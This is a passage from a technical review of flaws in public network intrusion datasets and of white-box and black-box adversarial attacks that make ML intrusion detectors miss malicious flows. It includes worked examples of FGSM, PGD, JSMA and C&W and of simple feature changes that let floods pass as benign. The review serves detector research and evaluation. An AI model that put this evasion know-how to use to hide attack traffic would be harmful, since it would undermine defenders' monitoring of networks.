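Overall accuracy was 0.99 on every version because the classes that changed most contain very few flows. The cross-site scripting score is unreliable because it rests on about seven test flows, a quarter of the 27 available. The paper's count of 447,362 attempted flows appears to be a mistake. It equals the drop in benign flows after the first repair, while only 9,103 flows moved from the attack classes to the new label.

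On the original data, the random forest got a reasonable score on botnet traffic for the wrong reason. It had learned to recognize the traffic by its reset packets, so it was detecting rejected connections. For the model trained on the final version of the data, the absence of resets was an important sign of botnet traffic. An attacker who altered the number of resets would therefore shift the two models' predictions in opposite directions.

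For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Liu and colleagues released a rebuilt dataset with corrected labels and the code that assigns them. York University offers another version, with labels based on the attackers' addresses and features from a new extractor called NTLFlowLyzer. It has 46 million records and 300 features, both far more than the original, so two papers that claim to use "CSE-CIC-IDS2018" may have trained on very different data.

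Flood and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' version to retest CADE, a method that recognizes when traffic no longer resembles its training data. The original test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 trained CADE on benign traffic and two attacks, then tested whether it could recognize a third, unseen attack. It also included the timestamp as a feature. The table gives the F1 scores with and without the timestamp.

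| Unseen attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Original data, with timestamp | Corrected data, with timestamp | Original data, no timestamp | Corrected data, no timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

On the original data, CADE relied heavily on the timestamp. Without it, the infiltration score fell from almost perfect to almost zero. On the corrected data, CADE recognized Hulk and infiltration almost perfectly even without the timestamp. Flood and colleagues describe the performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original, but of the three attacks, this is true only of SSH. Corrections can therefore raise or lower a score, so no fixed adjustment to old results can account for the errors.

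### Faults that corrections cannot remove

Better labels and features cannot make a repetitive attack more varied. Flood and colleagues studied this deeper problem in seven datasets, including CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but not CIC-DDoS2019. They call the faults "data design smells", after the programmers' term "code smell" for a sign of questionable design. A smell is a reason to investigate and does not by itself invalidate a result. They describe six:

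- **Poor data diversity:** the attack tool ran with fixed settings and produced much the same flow each time.
- **Highly dependent features:** a feature unrelated to how the attack works nearly gives away the label. These are shortcut features.
- **Unclear ground truth:** background traffic has an attack label for no stated reason.
- **Traffic collapse:** a configuration mistake, such as aiming at a closed port, removes almost all variety from a class.
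- **Artificial diversity:** network problems, such as lost and resent packets, make identical attacks look different.
- **Wrong labels:** the label does not describe what the flow did.

The first smell affects the evidence for LUCID, a well-known detector of denial-of-service attacks. LUCID feeds a neural network ten features from each of a flow's first packets, so ten packets give 100 numbers per flow. Its developers tested it on CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and the older ISCX 2012 dataset.

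In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the Apache web server's default page. As a result, 97% of the backward packet-size totals were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had that value. Flood and colleagues suspected that a much simpler detector would do just as well, so they trained a random forest on only three features of the first ten packets: total TCP size, total packet size and duration.

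| Detector, tested on CIC-IDS2017 | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.9988 | 0.9953 |
| Random forest on three features | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.9960 |
| The same random forest, without failed connections | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both detectors made most of their errors on failed connections, and the random forest made no errors once the researchers removed those connections. The experiment shows that testing on CIC-IDS2017 cannot establish whether LUCID's extra complexity helps. LUCID is not necessarily a poor detector, because a more varied network might need that complexity. Flood and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but after analyzing its traffic they expect similar results there.

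They did measure the smells in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 directly. To measure highly dependent features, they trained a random forest on one feature at a time to separate each attack from the background traffic and kept the best F1 score. To measure traffic collapse, they grouped similar flows into clusters, drew random pairs from each cluster and counted the pairs that were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.95). For traffic collapse, the table gives the figure for the most uniform cluster. The last column gives the results of the nearest-neighbor test that exposed SlowHTTPTest.

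| Attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Best F1 with one feature | Near-identical pairs | Flows that resemble another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| DoS GoldenEye | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| DoS SlowHTTPTest | 1.00 | 100% | 56% |
| DoS Slowloris | 0.99 | 89% | 0% |
| DDoS LOIC-HTTP | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| DDoS LOIC-UDP | 0.99 | 82% | 16% |
| DDoS HOIC | 1.00 | 88% | 0% |
| SSH password guessing | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
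| FTP password guessing | 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | 0.99 | 99% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.83 | 100% | 5% |
| Web password guessing | 0.79 | 100% | 21% |
| SQL injection | 0.77 | 85% | 21% |
| Infiltration | 0.63 | 32% | 65% |

For ten of the 14 attacks, one feature is enough for an F1 score of at least 0.99. Those ten make up at least 80% of all attack flows, based on the flow counts in *Deep Neural Mobile Networking*. The measures are only rough indicators. A high score in the last column can mean wrong labels or a difficult class, so Flood and colleagues also examined the packets by hand. When they ran the same measures on a public collection of mostly real-world data for anomaly detection, they found problems only about a third as often.

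Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), uses a different measure of complexity to compare intrusion datasets with benchmarks from other fields. By this measure, the intrusion datasets are simpler than even the simple benchmarks.

D'hooge and colleagues went further and allowed only one comparison per feature, such as "is the mean packet size above this value?" They averaged the answers from every feature that had some predictive power. Before training, they removed duplicate flows and known shortcuts such as addresses and timestamps. They report results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious flow a higher score than a random benign one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

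D'hooge and colleagues conclude that CIC-IDS2017 remains "trivial" to classify even after Engelen and colleagues' corrections. On the corrected dataset, a single comparison on one feature detected distributed denial of service with an AUROC of up to 0.998, and the combined model scored 0.97 or higher for every attack type tested.

### CIC-DDoS2019 and its DNS flows

There is less evidence on CIC-DDoS2019. D'hooge and colleagues included it only in a pool with CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and another dataset from the institute. On the pooled distributed denial-of-service flows, the best single comparison had an AUROC of 0.728, and the combined model reached 0.84 with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.87. D'hooge and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the greater variety of the combined data. The scores therefore don't show whether CIC-DDoS2019 alone is hard or easy to classify, and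 the study gives no separate result for DNS amplification.

None of these audits examines the DNS flows separately, but the rest of CIC-DDoS2019 gives reason for caution. Benign records are so scarce that a classifier trains on only a narrow range of normal behavior, and the records of TFTP and PortMap, two other reflection attacks over UDP, are highly repetitive. If the DNS flows are as uniform, a single threshold on packet size or rate might separate them from most benign traffic.

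Some versions of CICFlowMeter have a known fault that creates TCP appendices, which are flows made from the leftovers of TCP connections. The fault cannot affect the DNS flood directly, because UDP has no FIN packets. But if the institute used a faulty version, the benign web and email traffic in the same dataset could contain these flows. A classifier might then learn the shortcut of treating them as a sign of benign traffic.

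### What this does to an attack success rate

Suppose a classifier has learned from CIC-IDS2017 that a reply of about 11,595 bytes means a flood. An attacker who requests a different page gets a reply of a different size, and every flow passes as benign. The attack success rate is 100%, mostly because the institute attacked only one page when it made the dataset. The same change might achieve nothing against a classifier trained on floods of many different pages.

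Flood and colleagues used AJSMA to demonstrate the problem. AJSMA is a white-box attack by Sheatsley and colleagues that changes flow features while respecting some constraints on valid traffic. The experiment used UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset that comes from a different institution and has different features. One of these features is the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. Its starting value depends on the operating system, and the machines under attack in UNSW-NB15 ran a different mix of operating systems from those receiving benign traffic. Time-to-live and protocol features alone separated attack traffic from benign traffic with 98% accuracy.

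Flood and colleagues therefore tried a trivial attack. They changed every malicious flow's protocol to UDP and gave it time-to-live values typical of benign traffic, which AJSMA's rules allow. The attack needed no knowledge of the model's internals. In the table, 1.000 means the attack always succeeded.

| Target, on UNSW-NB15 | AJSMA | Trivial attack |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network used to build the attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
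| Other neural networks | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 1.000 |

The comparison is approximate, because the trivial attack has no model to build on and could not follow the original procedure exactly. Flood and colleagues accept that AJSMA may be the better attack in general. But if two simple changes always succeed, researchers cannot use UNSW-NB15 to determine which sophisticated attack is best.

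They did not repeat this experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and the same method could not be applied directly because CICFlowMeter does not record time-to-live values. A similar result is still plausible, since some single features in the 2018 data are strong predictors on their own. Anyone who reports a new attack on that dataset should first check whether changing the most revealing feature works equally well. This check would not show whether the change could be made in real traffic without stopping the attack.

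A random forest detected an HTTP attack class from ISCX 2012 with a near-perfect F1 score, relying mainly on the total bytes sent in each direction. When Flood and colleagues changed these two numbers without guidance from the model, the score fell quickly. They conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, because the attacker controls both numbers and the attack does not depend on them.

Shortcuts can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Researchers often prohibit changes to certain features so that altered flows stay plausible. If the initial window size is one of them, a classifier trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 can keep using it to recognize Hulk, whatever else the attacker changes. The evasion attempt then fails, but a version of Hulk with a different window size might evade the detector without any adversarial changes.

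Failed attacks in the data also distort the success rate. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious flows, 200 of which are connections that a closed port refused. An adversarial attack that disguises only those 200 has a 20% success rate, even though no harmful traffic has got through. Near-duplicate flows make results look more certain than they are. If 10,000 flows are almost identical, a change that works on one will probably work on nearly all of them, so testing them all provides little more evidence than testing one.

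### What flawed data can still show

Flood and colleagues don't recommend abandoning these datasets. They say that the captures contain valid examples of attacks and that some research, such as work on identifying operating systems from their traffic, doesn't depend on the faulty parts. Some adversarial research can use the data too. If altered flows fool a classifier trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, that proves a classifier with a high test score can still be vulnerable. Researchers can also use the data to compare how many queries or how much computing time two attacks need against the same model.

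Flaws in a benchmark can change how methods rank, even though flawed benchmarks are often defended on the grounds that the flaws affect every method equally. On UNSW-NB15, Flood and colleagues retested a method that adapts a detector to a new attack from only 100 examples. On the original data, its accuracy was 0.880, compared with 0.848 for an ordinary neural network that had trained for long enough. After they removed shortcut features and flows that appeared in several attack classes, the ordinary network scored slightly higher, at 0.844 compared with 0.835.

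Rankings are more believable when researchers use a corrected release, report each attack class separately and include a trivial attack and a simple detector as baselines. Flood and colleagues also advise against training and testing on the same attack from the same dataset. As an alternative, they generated new Hulk-style floods with 60 combinations of page size and network speed. In the most uniform cluster, 62% of pairs were near-identical, compared with 98% in CIC-IDS2017. Researchers can train on some of these runs and test on others, so a detector that has memorized one page size or connection speed will fail the test even without an adversarial attack.

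## How do attacks with full knowledge of the model work, and what did they achieve?

A white-box attacker usually calculates an adversarial example with one of four methods: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, the Jacobian saliency map attack or the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four come from research on images and work in feature space. They differ mainly in how they limit the size of the change.

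### One step on every feature

The simplest classifier to attack is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a detector uses three scaled features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, and treats any score above 0 as malicious. A flow with the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 gets this score:

2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2

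The detector flags it. Now suppose the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. The best choice is to move each feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the first and third features and raises the second. The flow becomes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3:

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.15

The detector now labels the flow benign. The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, and no other change within the limit lowers it further.

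Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this idea to neural networks. A network has no single weight for each feature, so the method uses the gradient of the loss instead. The loss J measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label y, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each feature x rose slightly. With θ for the model's parameters, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes:

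x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The aim is to maximize the loss without changing any feature by more than ε. All features can change at once, and the sign function makes them change by the same amount, even those that matter little.

Small changes to many features can add up, because the score of a linear model shifts by ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight. With 76 features and weights as large on average as those in the example, a change of 0.004 per feature would lower the score by the same 0.35. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation, because the networks it tested were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM often works anyway, but on a curved function a single straight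 step can miss an adversarial example that lies within the limit.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's objective as finding the change δ, within a set S of allowed changes, that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The update rule is:

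xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves any feature outside the allowed set to the nearest edge. With α = 0.04 and a limit of 0.1, the score in the linear example goes from 0.2 to 0.06, then to −0.08. A third step would take each feature 0.12 from its original value, so the projection reduces the change to 0.1 and the score ends at −0.15. FGSM gives the same result because the gradient of a linear model is constant. On a neural network, PGD can adjust each step to the changing gradient.

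Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images. The main studies of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019 below used the other three methods.

### As few features as possible

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), limits how many features change. It starts from the Jacobian, a table with the rate at which each output F of the network responds to each feature. For a target class t, such as "benign", the attack gives feature i this saliency score:

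- S(i) = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0, or if the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j is above 0
- S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j| otherwise

A feature therefore scores well only if raising it makes the target class more likely and the other classes less likely. A second version of the map reverses the signs to find features worth lowering. The attack changes the most salient features by a fixed amount θ (here a step size, not the model's parameters), recalculates the map and repeats until the label changes or the share of altered features reaches a cap, γ. AJSMA, which Flood and colleagues compared with a trivial attack, adapts this method.

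According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defenses, JSMA originally succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the features per input, though it was slow. An attacker on a network may have to change each of those features by a large amount, which could offset the advantage of altering so few.

### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack (C&W) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Instead of setting a limit and looking for the most damaging change within it, C&W looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. The common version minimises:

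‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the original and the altered input. In the second, Z is the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. This term shrinks as the target class's output rises relative to the highest output among the other classes, and κ sets the margin the attack aims for. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for a suitable value. To keep each altered feature between 0 and 1, C&W writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always stays in that range, and adjusts w. Other versions minimise the number of altered features or the largest single change. The elastic-net attack, used against a DNS amplification detector, builds on the same objective.

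The linear example shows how the three kinds of limit differ. The table gives the smallest change that brings the score from 0.2 to 0, assuming each method can choose its step size freely. A slightly larger change makes the flow pass as benign.

| Method | Change to the three features | Features changed | Largest single change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.057, +0.057, −0.057 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.099 |
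| JSMA | −0.100, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C&W | −0.076, +0.038, −0.019 | 3 | 0.076 | 0.087 |

Each method performs best on the measure it was designed to minimize, so comparing methods by Euclidean distance favors C&W.

### Three attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018

Pujari, Pacheco and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, tested FGSM, JSMA and C&W on a balanced sample of about 20% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that included every class. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and trained a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network of fully connected layers. The MLP had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 neurons.

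All the altered records came from attacks on the MLP, and the other three classifiers were then tested on the same records. Only the MLP results are therefore white-box, although the paper applies that term to the whole experiment. The direction of the attacks is also unclear. Pujari and colleagues write that the attacks targeted the normal class, which usually means pushing records toward the label "normal". But *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 study by Pacheco and Sun with the same design, describes the goal as getting the normal class misclassified.

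The changes were large. FGSM could shift each feature by up to 30% of its range (ε = 0.3) and altered an average of 136 features per record. C&W altered 157. These counts exceed the dataset's 79 columns, presumably because the researchers gave each category its own column of zeros and ones. JSMA could move a feature across its entire range (θ = 1) but was limited to 10% of features, yet the paper reports that it altered an average of 72 per record, or 42%, and does not explain the difference. The paper reports no restriction on which features could change.

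Which attack was strongest depends on the measure. On the MLP, C&W caused the largest fall in accuracy, from 0.62 to 0.35. JSMA caused the largest falls in recall, from 0.90 to 0.58, and in F1, from 0.89 to 0.43. FGSM cut accuracy to 0.38 but F1 only to 0.85. The baseline accuracy of 0.62 is oddly low beside an F1 of 0.89 and an AUC of 1.0, and elShehaby and Matrawy's networks reached 0.999 accuracy on the same dataset. The paper may have averaged its measures over the classes in different ways, so the accuracy figures are the least trustworthy.

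The transferred records damaged the decision tree most, cutting its F1 from 0.91 to 0.11 under JSMA. Pujari and colleagues conclude that the random forest was the most robust classifier, and its accuracy supports this, since it fell only from 0.92 to 0.84 under JSMA. But its recall fell from 0.91 to 0.57, lower than the support vector machine's 0.64 and about the same as the MLP's. They also didn't attack the forest directly, so the results don't show how it would hold up against an attack designed for it.

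### Which features matter in CIC-DDoS2019?

Mohammadian and colleagues deliberately restricted which features the attack could change. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 76 features from the training day of CIC-DDoS2019, and it reached an F1 of 98.97%. They then ran FGSM with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the attack can change. The masks followed the paper's forward, backward and whole-flow feature groups and three others that overlap with them: timing (27 features), packet headers (14) and packet payloads (16).

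The attack used only the 48.2 million records that the classifier had labeled correctly. The results below are for ε = 0.01.

| Features free to change | Share of all records whose label changed | Share of DNS records |
|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 39.76% | 32.58% |
| Forward, backward and whole-flow | 36.65% | 26.16% |
| Forward | 27.78% | 14.35% |
| Payload | 4.62% | 1.75% |
| Timing | 4.60% | 1.35% |
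| Whole-flow | 1.93% | 0.65% |
| Backward | 1.88% | 0.83% |
| Header | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Changing the forward features altered far more labels than changing any other single group, which fits the one-way traffic of most floods in the dataset. The size of the change mattered just as much. At ε = 0.001, changing all 76 features altered only 1.14% of labels overall and 0.35% of DNS labels. At ε = 0.1, it altered 58.31% of labels overall, and even changing the header group alone altered 16.19%.

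The classifier distinguished a dozen kinds of traffic, and Mohammadian and colleagues counted any changed label as a success, so these percentages are not evasion rates. A DNS flood record relabeled as "LDAP" counted as a success, even though the detector would still have raised an alert. The share of DNS records that passed as benign could be anywhere from 0 to 32.58%. The overall figures also include benign records, 6.47% of which were mislabeled as attacks when all features could change, so these false alarms counted as successes too.

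The overall rate depends heavily on TFTP, which made up 40% of the records and changed label only 1.69% of the time. Without TFTP, the rate for all features would be about 65% instead of 39.76%. Rates for the other attack types ranged from 8.24% for SYN floods to 90.50% for UDP floods. Mohammadian and colleagues conclude that CIC-DDoS2019 is more robust than CIC-IDS2017, but an average over such different classes depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the classifier.

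The TFTP results also show a weakness of FGSM. Changing only the 24 forward features altered 5.80% of TFTP labels, more than three times the rate for changing all 76 features. The best possible attack on all 76 must succeed at least as often as the best attack on the forward features, because it can leave the other 52 unchanged. FGSM did worse with all 76 because it moved every feature by the full ε, and some of those changes evidently counteracted others. A record may therefore be vulnerable even if FGSM fails to change its label, and an iterated attack might have found the changes that FGSM missed.

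### JSMA and C&W on CIC-DDoS2019

In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based NIDS*, Zafar, Malik and Haque (2026) used JSMA and C&W in a transfer attack. They had full knowledge of the substitute network but not of the target. Both networks learned from the same data, so the attacker knew much more than an outsider normally would.

The data had 227,148 records, about 53% of them attacks, with 80 standardised features. The study grouped all attacks into a single "DDoS" class, so it has no separate result for DNS amplification. The target had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, and the substitute had two, of 256 and 128. The researchers raised JSMA's step from 0.1 to 0.5 and the maximum share of features it could change from 10% to 30%. They reported no restriction on which features the adversarial attacks could change.

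At the strongest settings, the target's accuracy fell from 98.45% to 72.54% under JSMA and to 67.12% under C&W. The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with these. Its abstract gives falls of 26.58% and 31.33%, while its introduction gives 37% and 42%. Recall under JSMA is 72% in one table and 25% in another. In a third result, 82.18% of DDoS records passed as benign, which implies a recall of about 18%. The target still classified 93.33% of benign records correctly, so its accuracy would be about 54%. Different attack settings might explain some of the gaps, but the paper doesn't specify the settings behind each figure.

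Under the strongest JSMA setting, the substitute kept an accuracy of 78.65%, so the attack did less damage to the network it was built on than to the target. Zafar and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of strong transferability, but one would expect the attack to damage the substitute more. The study is evidence that records altered using one network can mislead another, but it does not establish how often.

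### Do deeper networks fail sooner?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) tested whether adding layers makes a network easier to attack. They trained five networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with one to five hidden layers, and five more on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. All ten faced FGSM. On the flow data, ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, and the study reports no restriction on which features could change.

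| Hidden layers | Recall on flows, no attack | Recall, ε = 0.06 | Recall, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy on MNIST, no attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.700 | 0.883 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.533 | 0.889 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.285 | 0.874 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.325 | 0.907 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.895 | 0.451 |

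On the flow data, extra layers did not help without an attack and made recall much worse under one. On MNIST, the deeper networks were slightly more robust. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this difference to the number of inputs. An image has 784 pixels, enough to make even a shallow network vulnerable. A flow record has only 78 features, so a shallow network gives the attacker few opportunities, and each added layer creates more.

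Pujari and colleagues found that the attacks did less damage on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 than on two other intrusion datasets, and suggested its larger number of features as a possible reason. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest the opposite effect, and the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues supports them, since more features give small changes more chances to add up. But neither study varied the number of features while holding the data fixed, as a proper test would require.

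The five networks differed in width as well as depth. The fourth and fifth had a layer of 512 neurons, far wider than any in the first three. Calculated from the layer sizes, the network with three hidden layers has about 30,000 parameters and the one with four has about 145,000, yet the larger network had slightly better recall at ε = 0.1. The fifth layer added only about 8,000 parameters, and recall fell to zero. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Chance might explain part of it, because the study gives only one result per network and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

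Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers needed much larger networks to withstand strong attacks. This is consistent with the result on flows because Mądry and colleagues trained their networks on adversarial examples, and a network needs extra capacity to learn the more complicated boundary this requires. elShehaby and Matrawy trained theirs on ordinary data, which doesn't direct a larger network's extra capacity toward robustness.

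elShehaby and Matrawy recommend shallow networks as a first line of defense. That goes somewhat further than their evidence, since FGSM takes only one step and the shallow networks might do much worse against PGD. What the experiment does support is that a designer gains nothing in accuracy from extra layers on this dataset and may lose robustness. That is a good reason to start small, though even the smallest network missed 30% of malicious flows at the strongest setting.

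### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table summarizes the four studies. For studies that tested several settings, it shows the strongest one discussed above, except for Mohammadian and colleagues, whose detailed results are for ε = 0.01.

| Study and dataset | Model | Attack and limit | Restriction on features | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pujari and colleagues, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | MLP, 2 hidden layers | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | None reported | F1 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
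| Same | Same | JSMA, θ = 1, γ = 0.1 | None reported, apart from the cap on their number | F1 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Same | Same | C&W, no fixed limit | None reported | F1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1 hidden layer | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | None reported | Recall | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| Same | 5 hidden layers | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | None reported | Recall | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Mohammadian and colleagues, CIC-DDoS2019 | MLP, 2 hidden layers | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | None in this run | Labels changed | – | 39.76% |
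| Same | Same | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Forward features only | Labels changed | – | 27.78% |
| Zafar and colleagues, CIC-DDoS2019 | 3 hidden layers, attacked through a substitute | JSMA, θ = 0.5, γ = 0.3 | None reported, apart from the cap on their number | Accuracy | 98.45% | 72.54% |
| Same | Same | C&W, no fixed limit | None reported | Accuracy | 98.45% | 67.12% |

The studies measure ε in different units. In Pujari and colleagues' data, 0.3 is 30% of a feature's range, while in elShehaby and Matrawy's, 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. For a feature whose range covers 20 standard deviations, Pujari and colleagues' step is 60 times as long. Yet their attack hardly changed F1, while elShehaby and Matrawy's reduced recall to zero, so step size cannot explain the difference. Mohammadian and colleagues do not state how they scaled their features, so it is unclear how large a change their 0.01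 represents.

The studies also set different tasks. The networks of elShehaby and Matrawy and of Zafar and colleagues classified records as benign or malicious. The other two studies used many classes, so an attack could be mislabelled as another attack and still be detected. The class mix differs too, from Pujari and colleagues' balanced sample to a dataset in which 40% of the records are TFTP. F1, recall, accuracy and the share of changed labels respond differently to the same errors, and none of the four studies gives enough detail to convert all its results into another's measure.

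A fairer comparison keeps the model and data fixed. *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) tested all four attacks against the same model on CIC-IDS2017. Accuracy fell from 98.54% to 56.81% under PGD, 57.95% under FGSM, 61.74% under C&W and 66.58% under JSMA. This order is still provisional because the paper does not give the limits used for each attack, and a larger ε or a higher cap on altered features could reverse it.

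## How do attacks work when the attacker cannot see inside the model?

An attacker who cannot calculate the model's gradient needs another way to learn which changes make a flow look benign. The attacker can guide the search with the detector's scores, its labels, or a substitute model. Generative networks and genetic searches use the same kinds of feedback to produce altered flows.

### Learning from scores

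If the detector returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the result. Take the linear detector from the previous section, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the flow that scored 0.2. Raising the first feature by 0.01 gives a score of 0.22, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.18. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the distance of 0.02 gives 2, the hidden weight. The general formula for feature i is:

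gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score, h is a small step, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. This takes two queries per feature, or 152 queries for a single gradient over 76 features. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) saves queries by testing only a few features at each step. Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the features in random directions and average the results. With both methods, the attacker can use the estimated gradient much as a white-box attacker would use the real one.

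### Learning from labels alone

Labels carry much less information. In the example, the detector labels the flow malicious at both 0.22 and 0.18, so the attacker learns nothing from comparing the two queries. The attacker can still find the decision boundary by starting from a flow that passes as benign and moving toward the malicious one.

Suppose a benign flow has the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the malicious flow has the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The attacker first tries a flow halfway between them, which scores −0.45 and passes. A flow a quarter of the way from the malicious flow to the benign one scores −0.125 and also passes. A flow an eighth of the way along scores 0.0375, and the detector flags it. The attacker cannot see these scores, but after three queries knows that the boundary lies between an eighth and a quarter of the way along.

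Four methods develop this idea differently:

- **Boundary** takes random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring the altered flow closer to the original while it still passes.
- **HopSkipJump** estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points, which takes it there in fewer steps.
- **Opt-Attack** searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest.
- **Pointwise** adds random noise until the label changes, then restores the original features one at a time wherever the flow still passes.

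### Substitutes, generators and genetic search

The main requirement of a transfer attack is suitable data for training the substitute.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. For evasion, a generator produces altered malicious records, and a discriminator learns to imitate the detector and so acts as a substitute for it. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes one example, IDSGAN, which queries the detector repeatedly during training and was tested on the older NSL-KDD dataset. After training, the generator can produce new records without further queries.

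A genetic search starts with a population of altered flows. It keeps those that come closest to evading the detector, combines their features, adds random changes and repeats. Because it has to rank the candidates, scores help it far more than labels. In *GAOR*, Thompson and Suomalainen (2025) list needing no gradients as an advantage of the method and slowness as a weakness.

### Why decision trees need other methods

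A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the flow lasts longer than 3 seconds. Changing the duration from 2 to 2.1 seconds doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. At exactly 3 seconds the output jumps, and the gradient does not exist. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add up many trees, but their output is still flat between jumps, so FGSM and PGD have no slope to follow.

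Estimating the gradient from scores does not fully solve this problem, because a small test change usually leaves the trees' score unchanged. Boundary searches work better, since they only need to know which side of the decision boundary a flow is on. Attackers can also alter flows to fool a neural network and hope that the same flows fool the trees, as Pujari and colleagues did.

### TIKI-TAKA: five attacks on three neural networks

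The most detailed black-box test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, which describes TIKI-TAKA, a framework for attacking and defending detectors. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras trained three neural networks on 65 features: an MLP; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for local patterns in its input; and a C-LSTM, which adds layers for sequences to a CNN. When classifying traffic as benign or malicious, each network had an accuracy of 0.987 and a recall of about 0.95. The researchers also trained versions that distinguished benign traffic from each of the 14 attacks.

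The attacker in this test learns only whether the detector blocked a flow, for example by seeing that a web request got no reply. NES normally uses scores, but Zhang and colleagues consider it suitable here too.

The attacks could change 22 features:

- the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the time between forward packets, and the same four figures for backward packets
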